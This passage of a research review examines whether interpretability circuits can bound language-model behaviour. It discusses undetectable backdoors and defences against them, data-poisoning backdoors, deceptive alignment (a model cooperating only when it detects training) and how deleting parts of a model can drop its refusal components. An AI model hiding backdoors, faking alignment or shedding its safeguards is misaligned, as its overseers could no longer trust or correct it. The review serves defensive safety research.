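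All three assumptions are unproved. Each would be false if P equalled NP, but P ≠ NP isn't known to imply any of them. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis wouldn't by itself disprove them, because they require only that no polynomial-time attack exists.

Undetectable backdoors also limit which classifiers can be certified as robust. Suppose a training method normally produces classifiers that small changes to the input can't fool, but an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in them. A sound verifier must never certify a backdoored classifier, because small changes can fool it. If the verifier is also efficient, it must refuse to certify almost all clean classifiers too, since otherwise anyone could use it to detect the backdoors.

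Some defences don't require anyone to find the backdoor. The bank can supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. It can also add random noise to each application, which counters the backdoor if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes can be. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive a little further training.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

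Defenders have an easier task if they only need to judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work by researchers at ARC, describe this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
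4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function's full description. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs on which the altered function differs from the original, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. For a VC dimension of one million, that means the two functions differ on far fewer than one input in a million.

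The defender wins by taking a small random sample of inputs, labelling them with the suspect function, and learning a new function from them. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the current input. Altered inputs are so rare that most samples contain none, so the vote usually gives the clean answer. If the suspect function gives a different answer, the defender rejects the input.

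This strategy is practical only for classes of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for logic circuits of polynomial size, which neural networks can imitate. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes a kind of obfuscation that scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Cryptographers have constructed such obfuscation from other hardness assumptions, which are also unproved. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself contradict those assumptions.

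Decision trees allow a much faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the yes-or-no questions an input passes through before it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million passes through 30 or more questions. To change the answer for only a few inputs, an attacker usually has to add a long series of questions that singles them out, so the defender can reject any input that passes through an unusually long series.

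Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it depends on how the function reaches its answer. A similar defence for a neural network might reject any input that activates a normally silent component. But a backdoor doesn't need a silent component. One of their examples, found by Thomas Read, is a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simple clean formula on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A defender might have to simplify the formula before they could detect the backdoor.

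### Networks produced by ordinary training

The networks in these proofs are artificial, and ordinary training may produce networks that are easier to analyse. On small networks, verifiers already solve many problems that would be intractable in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers can translate some circuit problems on known inputs into problems about logical formulas that have good practical solvers. They accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the mixed results of existing search methods suggest otherwise. This evidence is indirect, because those methods could also fail on easy problems if they are crude.

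Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce cryptographic obfuscation. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated informally, meaning its workings are hard for people to untangle. Their main concern is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training.

The game is only a rough model of this problem. Its attacker has to make the backdoor work for a random trigger, whereas in deceptive alignment the trigger would emerge from training. Relearning the function might also recreate the deception, since similar training produced it. But developers have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which might help them find the trigger even in an obfuscated network.

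An attacker who can tamper only with training data is also limited in what they can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. This argument does not rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are computationally hard.

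Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's attempt to reconstruct the rule for recognising triggers both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs labelled examples that represent the trigger, which developers who have never seen the trigger don't have. The result also covers only reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

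Partial bounds are still possible when nobody can search every input. Suppose a system rejects any input that moves a component outside the circuit away from the fixed value used to ablate it. On every input the system accepts, the circuit and the model then give exactly the same output, so the first premise of the argument for a bound holds with δ = 0, even if nobody knows what the other components do. In a language model, almost every input would move many of those components slightly, so engineers would have to allow small movements and use the weights to bound their effect.

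### Deploying the circuit alone

A more drastic option is to delete everything outside the circuit and deploy what remains. The circuit is then the whole system, so nobody has to prove that it matches the original model on new inputs. Any dormant components that were deleted can no longer cause harm, and the smaller network may be easier to verify.

Engineers still have to establish how the circuit behaves. In the silent-neuron network, the circuit "x" breaks the output limit of 4 when the input exceeds 4. Tests on [0, 1] can't rule this out for either the circuit or the full model. A circuit may also contain a backdoor, because hidden behaviour can depend on parts that are always active, as in Read's example.

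Deletion can also remove safeguards. If all the source prompts are harmless requests, the components that make a model refuse harmful requests may have no effect on P, so a search would leave them out of the circuit. The deployed circuit might then answer dangerous questions that the full model would have refused.

### Removing features from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with a more limited form of deletion, in which parts of a circuit are removed and the rest of the network is kept. The researchers first trained a classifier, based on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender instead of profession.

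Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into interpretable features. They found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's answers. They looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

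| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. The edited classifier came close to this, although the researchers used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors to make the edit. Removing the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender in the balanced data gave the same overall accuracy for profession but only 62.9% in the worst group, so human judgement worked at least as well. Individual neurons were too hard to interpret for the method to work. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose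 55 neurons to remove, accuracy for profession reached only 75.5%.

The experiment is good evidence that knowing a circuit can help people change a model's behaviour on new inputs as intended, but it doesn't bound that behaviour. The test data came from the same collection of biographies as the training data and differed from it in one known way. The search could find only features that affected the classifier's answers on the training biographies, so it would have missed a dormant feature that uses gender in other texts. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, which could carry information about gender.

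In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) review work that applies similar edits to image generators, using sparse autoencoders to suppress unwanted concepts, and related work that adjusts neurons linked to bias. They warn that an autoencoder may not contain a feature for the unwanted concept. Even if it does, the remaining features or the activity that the autoencoder doesn't explain might still produce the concept after researchers switch that feature off.

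## Whether circuits found on one kind of input hold on others

The biographies experiment tested an edited classifier after one known change to its inputs. Other researchers find a circuit on one set of prompts, rewrite the prompts, and check whether the old circuit still reproduces the model's output, whether a new search finds the same components, and whether those components still do the same job. A safety bound depends on the first check, but many studies instead report how much the components overlap, and the two can give different results.

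### The indirect object circuit with more repeated names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit is supposed to suppress the repeated name, so it should fail when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had tested only the full model on such prompts. In some of Nainani and colleagues' prompts both names appear twice, and in others Mary appears three times and John twice. They ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, then looked for a new circuit for each kind.

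| Average logit difference | Full model | Old circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The old circuit succeeded where its explanation predicted failure, and it did better than the full model. The ablation caused this. In the original prompts only John is repeated, so the circuit connects only the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. Running the circuit alone replaces the signals from every other word with averages, so those heads never detect that Mary is repeated too, and the circuit suppresses John every time. In the full model the heads detect both repeated names, so the model partly suppresses Mary as well.

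On the prompts with three Marys, the old circuit's lead exceeds the model's by 1.95 on average, which is more than the model's entire lead. Overestimating the lead is the dangerous error for a safety bound, because the circuit appears to have a margin that the model lacks.

The new circuits use the same 26 heads and all 110 of the old edges. They add 10 edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, so the old edges make up 92% and 85% of the edges in the new circuits. The heads also keep their roles, except that the S-inhibition heads can now suppress either name. Despite this overlap, the old circuit's lead was 2.6 times the model's. The edges missing from the old circuit resemble dormant components, since they had little effect on the original prompts.

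The study covers one small model and one task, and the new circuits recover only 77% and 78% of the model's lead. Nainani and colleagues built these circuits by adding edges to the old one. They also checked every head in the model for a large direct effect, but that check could miss a mechanism made of many weak heads.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a much larger test on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides indirect object identification, the tasks were addition, continuing repeated sequences, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model is given a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to predict what a particular box contains.

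They wrote 32 versions of these tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. For each version, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then paired versions that differ in one respect and tested each version's circuit on 200 prompts from the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other version's own circuit by more than the sampling noise in the test prompts could explain.

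Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither, so 100 of the 272 individual transfers failed. The table shows the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Scores are the percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, and edge similarity runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Versions A and B | A's circuit on B (B's own) | B's circuit on A (A's own) | Edge similarity |
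|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names / letters | 56 (83) | 60 (73) | 0.30 |
| Llama | Names / letters | 78 (92) | 79 (90) | 0.38 |
| Qwen | Names / letters | 76 (84) | 66 (93) | 0.39 |
| Llama | Three people / extra sentence | 91 (98) | 73 (98) | 0.47 |
| Llama | 1st item / 8th item | 52 (91) | 79 (97) | 0.45 |
| Qwen | 3rd item / 8th item | 39 (93) | 96 (108) | 0.46 |
| Qwen | 4th item / 8th item | 63 (93) | 92 (98) | 0.48 |

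Replacing the names "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y" stopped the circuits from transferring in all three models. The entity-binding pairs use a list of eight items and differ only in the position of the item being asked about. Some failures to transfer in one direction were even larger. In Qwen, the circuit for the first item scored 27% on questions about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scored 93%.

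Rai and colleagues treat the two-way failures as their strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms, but some of these failures support that claim only weakly. When Qwen's circuit for the eighth item was run on questions about the third, it scored 96%, while the third item's own circuit scored 108%. A score of 100% would match the model's average exactly, so the transferred circuit was closer to the model. This still counts as a failure because under the criterion a higher score is better, even above 100%. The allowance for noise also covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit.

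Searching on a wider range of prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts, the search in Llama returned one circuit that scored 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. The circuits found on each task alone scored only −17% and 12% on the other task, where a negative score is worse than ablating everything. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of the single-task circuits. A circuit that scores well on varied data can therefore contain two separate mechanisms, and averaging over prompts may leave out much of a mechanism that only a few of them use.

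To address this, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which edges matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. The grouping mostly separated the two versions in all seven pairs in the table, without using their labels. In four of the pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different versions. The transport formula requires such groups, but Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to one.

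### Why overlap and behaviour come apart

The edge similarity in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For circuits of equal size, the seven values correspond to sharing 46% to 65% of edges. Rai and colleagues report an index of 0.58, or about 73% of edges shared, for circuits from two halves of the same data, and 0.026 for random circuits. A similarity of 0.48 is therefore less alarming than it looks, because the index is typically only 0.58 even when the kind of prompt stays the same.

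Overlap also barely distinguished the transfers that worked from those that failed. The median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had an index of 0.36, lower than six of the seven pairs in the table. Yet on each version of the task, the two circuits' scores matched to the nearest percentage point.

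Intersection over union (shared edges divided by all distinct edges in the two circuits) can be a poor guide to whether circuits behave alike, because it gives every edge equal weight. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each, and ten edges in each produce nearly all of its effect on the model's output. If the circuits share only those ten, they behave alike, but the index is 0.05. If they share the other 90 instead, the index is 0.82, but they may behave quite differently.

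The index also depends on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and, in the Gemma-2 models, found indices between 0.62 and 1.00 when it counted whole components. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. When it counted individual neurons, the average overlap was never above 0.12. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block for different purposes.

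Even the choice of comparison text can change the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for circuits in Gemma-2-2B by contrasting prompts that show a behaviour with comparison prompts that don't. It then uses the circuits to build steering vectors, directions added to the activations to change the behaviour. On one task, replacing the comparison prompts with unrelated web text reduced the edge index to 0.07, but the steering vectors stayed similar and had similar effects. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the method failed completely when the comparison text lacked the multiple-choice format.

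For these reasons, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures structural and functional overlap separately. Structural overlap is the share of edges that circuits have in common, and functional overlap is how well one task's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on another task. Only functional overlap bears directly on the first premise of the argument for a bound.

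### Circuits with few neurons in common

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, examined a case in which low overlap hides a functional connection. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct what comes one or two steps before or after an item in a cycle, such as the days of the week or the months. The model's activations arrange such items roughly in a circle. For seven of these tasks, they found small sets of neurons in one layer that supported the right answers. The sets overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.122.

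They then moved activations between tasks. For example, they could zero the weekday neurons while the model answered a question about months, which reduced the right answer's lead. They could then set those neurons to their values from a weekday question. This restored more of the lost lead when the weekday question asked for the same number of steps in the same direction than when it asked for a different step. The difference averaged 65% of the lost lead across 42 ordered pairs of tasks. So neurons selected for one task can carry information that another task uses, even when the search for the other task selects mostly different neurons.

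The experiment restores the weekday neurons' own activity and never puts the weekday circuit in place of the months circuit, so it doesn't show that the two circuits are interchangeable. Only three of the seven circuits still met the researchers' standard for reproducing the behaviour when tested on new wordings. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave too few usable comparisons for the main analysis.

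Overlap between circuits can still give some indication of whether a model will generalize. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. Overlap with the circuit for digits was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. Across models, this overlap correlated with accuracy at 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish, but the correlation in Italian was not statistically significant.

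This result is about whether the model gets the sum right, not whether a circuit matches the model. A model that fails at Italian sums may show low overlap because it never uses its arithmetic circuit on them. De Varda and colleagues measure which units are active in both formats but not what those units compute, and they think formal guarantees are still far off.

### A grammar circuit that mostly carries over

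The best evidence that circuits transfer comes from a simple rule of grammar, subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B predicts "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, and tested it on other kinds of sentence.

In the table, necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when researchers replace the circuit's activations with average values. Sufficiency is the share of the full switch between singular and plural that happens when they copy only the circuit's activations from the matching sentence.

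| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase such as "to the cabinet" (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause in which the noun is the subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause in which the noun is the object | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between noun and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 73% | 82% |

The circuit plays a similar part in all of these sentences, including 80 natural ones, but it fails when the researchers add an adverb. Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism. The model still preferred the right verb on average on the original sentences after they ablated the circuit. They recalculated the average activations for each new kind of sentence, which requires examples of that kind.

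Tests on natural text also support some findings about induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified four such heads in the model OLMoE using artificial sequences. On ordinary web text, removing them did 7.5 times as much damage to the model's top predictions as removing random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads matter on web text, but it doesn't establish how much of the behaviour they explain.

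Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same grammatical rule. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences, written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap between their circuits. They argue that nobody can cover every possible template, so nobody can reliably predict how altering a task's circuit will affect the model's behaviour on a new template. Training models to be sparse didn't clearly help.

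The evidence for separate circuits comes mainly from comparing how similar their edges are, while Yao and colleagues measured the effect of an intervention. The studies also used different models. Both results could hold in the same network if one route carries most of the information in every sentence and each template adds edges of its own. Makou and colleagues point out that comparisons like these usually change the structure of a prompt as well as its words.

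A circuit can also move when developers train the model further. Early in Pythia-1B's training, two attention heads carried most of the information about number. By the end, a different head had taken over, although accuracy was above 94% at both points. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Circuits for low and high numbers transferred well within a model. But for low numbers, a small circuit from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-7B had a faithfulness of 0.29 in the original version, compared with 0.92 for the original version's own circuit.

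### Neuron groups that transfer for the wrong reason

The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks what such a demonstration establishes. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group, but didn't test Goodfire's neurons.

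Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question about who the main character is into the two-step question. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons' activations never did. Changing the preference rarely required the whole group. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough.

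When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets' effects kept almost the same order from weakest to strongest, with median rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. These correlations don't measure the size of the effects, and they include only rephrasings that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. Each group mostly affected the question it came from. Its median effect there was 152% to 189% of the right answer's lead, compared with only 9% to 18% on other two-step questions. An effect above 100% is enough to put another answer ahead.

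Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected the model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27% on the original questions and 24% on ten new ones, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual tests, the group was causal and transferred to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model depends on that constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about any particular city.

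An effect that transfers to new inputs is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism that computes the answer. A more informative control replaces the activations with values from similar questions. The study is small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model, and interventions were made only at the last token of each prompt.

### When the format changes

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested how much this depends on format, studying activations rather than a circuit. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT". They then copied the activations at the examples' outputs into a prompt for another task and checked whether the model switched to the first task.

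The best result was 96%, when copying activations from all the example tokens switched the model from repeating words to capitalising them. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, copying from the outputs caused a switch only 16.7% of the time on average. Small differences in format could prevent a switch entirely, with 0% transfer between writing "CAT" and "CAT." and between answering "5" and "five". But transfer was 90% between repeating a word with and without a comma, and at least 95% between different pairs of labels for positive and negative sentiment.

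Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations encode a template for the output rather than the abstract task. A result of 0% shows only that these activations don't carry the task from one format to the other. The model may still capitalise words by the same mechanism when a full stop follows. The main experiments used one model, with smaller replications on three others, and all the tasks were simple. One control also weakens the result. When Cheng and Zhang shuffled the copied activations among positions, the strongest pair still transferred 55% of the time, compared with 95% in the correct order.

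*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests whether a circuit found using examples with arbitrary labels also works on natural categories, such as animals, and on labels with relevant meanings. In Qwen3-4B, after the researchers added more heads, the circuit alone preserved the model's preference for the right label to within measurement error. Circuits in Llama and SmolLM3 models preserved only some of this preference.

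However, the meaning of the labels also influenced the answer, through a route outside the circuit. This influence was about as strong as the examples' influence, so the two nearly cancelled out when the researchers swapped the labels. Prompts with arbitrary labels could not have revealed this route, because their labels have no relevant meaning.

### From new wording to a new environment

All these changes are small compared with moving to a new deployment environment. Most alter the wording or format of a short prompt and examine a single word of the answer. The tests on Wikipedia and web text use natural writing, but only at places where the known task occurs. An AI assistant may receive long conversations, documents and the output of other programs, and nobody marks which task each passage involves. The image domains used to test the Circuit Alignment Score differ more, but they also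 come from fixed datasets with known classes. None of the experiments here tests a circuit for refusal or deception, or uses inputs that an attacker has chosen.

The researchers also chose which changes to make, so the 100 failures in 272 transfers don't estimate a failure rate for new environments.

Failures after small changes are still informative, because a new environment will usually include some users who write letters instead of names, spell out numbers or add an adverb. If a circuit's average output differs from the model's by more than δ after one of these changes, no set Z that contains those prompts can satisfy the first premise. Successes support narrower conclusions. Rai and colleagues compared versions that differed in one feature, so even their 43 two-way successes don't establish what happens when a prompt combines letters for names, a passive verb and a third person.

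## Whether internal mechanisms predict behaviour on unseen inputs

A circuit that doesn't match the model exactly on new inputs may still help predict when the model will go wrong. One study tests this by trying to predict which of a model's answers are wrong, and another by trying to predict which of several rules a model will follow on inputs unlike any it has seen.

### Counterfactual simulation

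In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) look for a causal variable on familiar prompts and use it to detect errors on altered ones. They assume a model that reliably gets a type of question right uses the same mechanism each time, so an answer produced in another way is more likely to be wrong.

In the indirect object task, the variable is whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. Huang and colleagues search for the part of the activations that holds this variable, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. They then apply counterfactual simulation to each new prompt, such as one saying that Mary and John were working at the office and that John decided to give someone a book.

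1. Run the model on the new prompt. Store its answer, "Mary", and the activations that should hold the position "first".
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model gets right, such as one in which Alice and Bob are at the shop and Alice gives something to Bob. Replace its position activations with the stored ones.
3. Let the model finish. If the stored activations really do hold "first", the model should now answer "Alice" instead of "Bob".
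4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The share of runs that give the expected answer is the score, and a low score suggests that the original answer was wrong.

The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare. To know what to expect in step 3, Huang and colleagues infer the position either from the model's answer or from the new prompt. If they use the answer, they can miss a mistake in which the model computes the wrong position and then uses it in the normal way. Every swap would give the expected result, so the wrong answer would get a high score. Using the prompt avoids this problem, but it requires working out the right position, which already gives the right answer.

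### Results on altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: indirect object identification, judging whether a price fell within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss the Harry Potter books. They altered the prompts for each task in two ways, making ten shifts in all. Accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points.

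They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The earlier methods use either the model's confidence in its answer or a classifier trained on activations not chosen for their causal role. The table covers six of the ten shifts and shows the best earlier method for each.

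| Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: names in Chinese | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Price range: different currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Country of a city: both worked examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions: a distracting fifth option | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.772 | 0.739 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 |

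Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, mainly because its scores fell less when the inputs changed. On the original price questions, a classifier trained on the prompt's last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With a new currency symbol, the classifier fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856.

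The country task shows the same pattern. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another country. The model's accuracy was 89% when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. Over the same range, the AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while the AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation, in the version that compares final answers, stayed between 0.916 and 0.947.

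Some of the gain comes from choosing the right activations. When the names were in Chinese, a classifier trained to detect errors scored 0.607 on the last token's activations and 0.806 on those that hold the position. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that causal variables are more robust signals than other activations. However, they also found activations in early layers that scored well on interchange interventions, a causal test, but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

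All ten shifts leave the correct rule unchanged. A price of $5 is between $2 and $8 in any currency, so a model that keeps using its usual mechanism keeps getting the answer right. In a new environment, the rule may change. Suppose a shop counts the end points as part of the range, but the model's mechanism excludes them. The model would be wrong about an item priced at exactly $8, but counterfactual simulation could still give the answer a high score because the mechanism worked as usual.

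The largest gains in the table are also on tasks where a short program could check the answers. The gain was only 0.04 on exam questions, where researchers know something about how the model selects an option but little about how it solves the problem. The Harry Potter task is the closest to a safety requirement, and the method did worse than the model's own confidence on one of that task's two shifts.

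### Networks that learn different rules from the same data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares many models instead of many answers from one model. It tries to predict the rule a model will follow from the model's internals, while circuit stability and the Circuit Alignment Score relate those internals to the model's accuracy.

They trained 270 small transformers to label sequences of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

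- **Equal count:** the sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal and, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

Every training sequence either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them correctly, like "(())", or did neither, like "(()". The new test sequences, such as "())(", have equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so counting brackets and checking nesting give opposite answers. The training distribution contains no such sequences, so no amount of testing on sequences drawn from it could distinguish a network that counts from one that checks nesting.

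All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences, but their accuracy differed widely on the new ones. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while two-layer networks tended towards it. Three-layer networks varied greatly, even when they differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the networks processed familiar sequences. In "())(", closing brackets outnumber opening ones after the third bracket, so that position is a violation. Some attention heads consistently separate violations from other positions by giving one kind more attention than the other. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar sequences that contain both kinds of position.

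Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most new sequences. However, 32% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would miss them.

The training settings alone often predicted a network's behaviour on unseen inputs better than its attention heads did. When Li and colleagues tested predictions on networks held back at random, the presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85, while the training settings, including the number of layers, gave 0.95. On networks with combinations of depth and regularisation that were not used to fit the predictor, the heads did better, at 0.73, while the settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The heads therefore carry some information that the settings don't, but they also became less reliable on these new combinations.

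Li and colleagues found a similar result in 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. The models could succeed on familiar sentences by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Models with an early head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary were more likely to move that auxiliary in new sentences (AUC-ROC 0.76).

Even correctly predicting which rule a network follows leaves much of its behaviour unpredicted. Li and colleagues counted a bracket network as following the nesting rule if it got more than half the new sequences right. Only 28 of the 270 networks got at least 90% right, and three got every sequence right.

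### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A natural explanation is that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removes any pattern that tracks violations. On familiar sequences, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. On new sequences, accuracy often changed a lot, and whether it rose or fell depended on the type of head.

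Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Networks with these heads got worse at the nesting rule after the ablation, as expected. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the sequence ends with more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise attend to the other positions. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but the heads made it follow the rule less closely, since these networks improved after the ablation. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

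Someone with access only to familiar sequences could not have found this, because the result depends on classifying heads by what they do on the new sequences. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar sequences, ablating either type tended to reduce accuracy on the new ones. One reason is that 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar sequences switched to consistently favouring violations on the new ones.

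The size of an ablation's effect on familiar sequences also poorly predicted its effect on new ones, with a correlation of only 0.24. A circuit search on familiar inputs would make these attention patterns look nearly irrelevant and could leave them out, although they strongly affect the network's behaviour on other inputs. The reversal did not occur in the question task, where ablating the relevant heads changed almost nothing on either kind of sentence.

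### A heuristic that appears only on new inputs

Some networks followed neither rule on the new sequences. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. This happened in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. No network trained with weight decay did this.

The first-bracket rule would be only about 75% accurate on familiar sequences. It labels every properly nested sequence correctly, because these all start with an opening bracket, but it mislabels half of the others. The networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences, so they must have been doing something else there.

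Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a leftover circuit that forms early in training and that the network later learns to suppress only on familiar inputs. In support, they found that many one-layer networks that ended up counting brackets had earlier matched the heuristic's accuracy on new sequences. Weight decay may remove such leftover circuits. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not locate the circuit.

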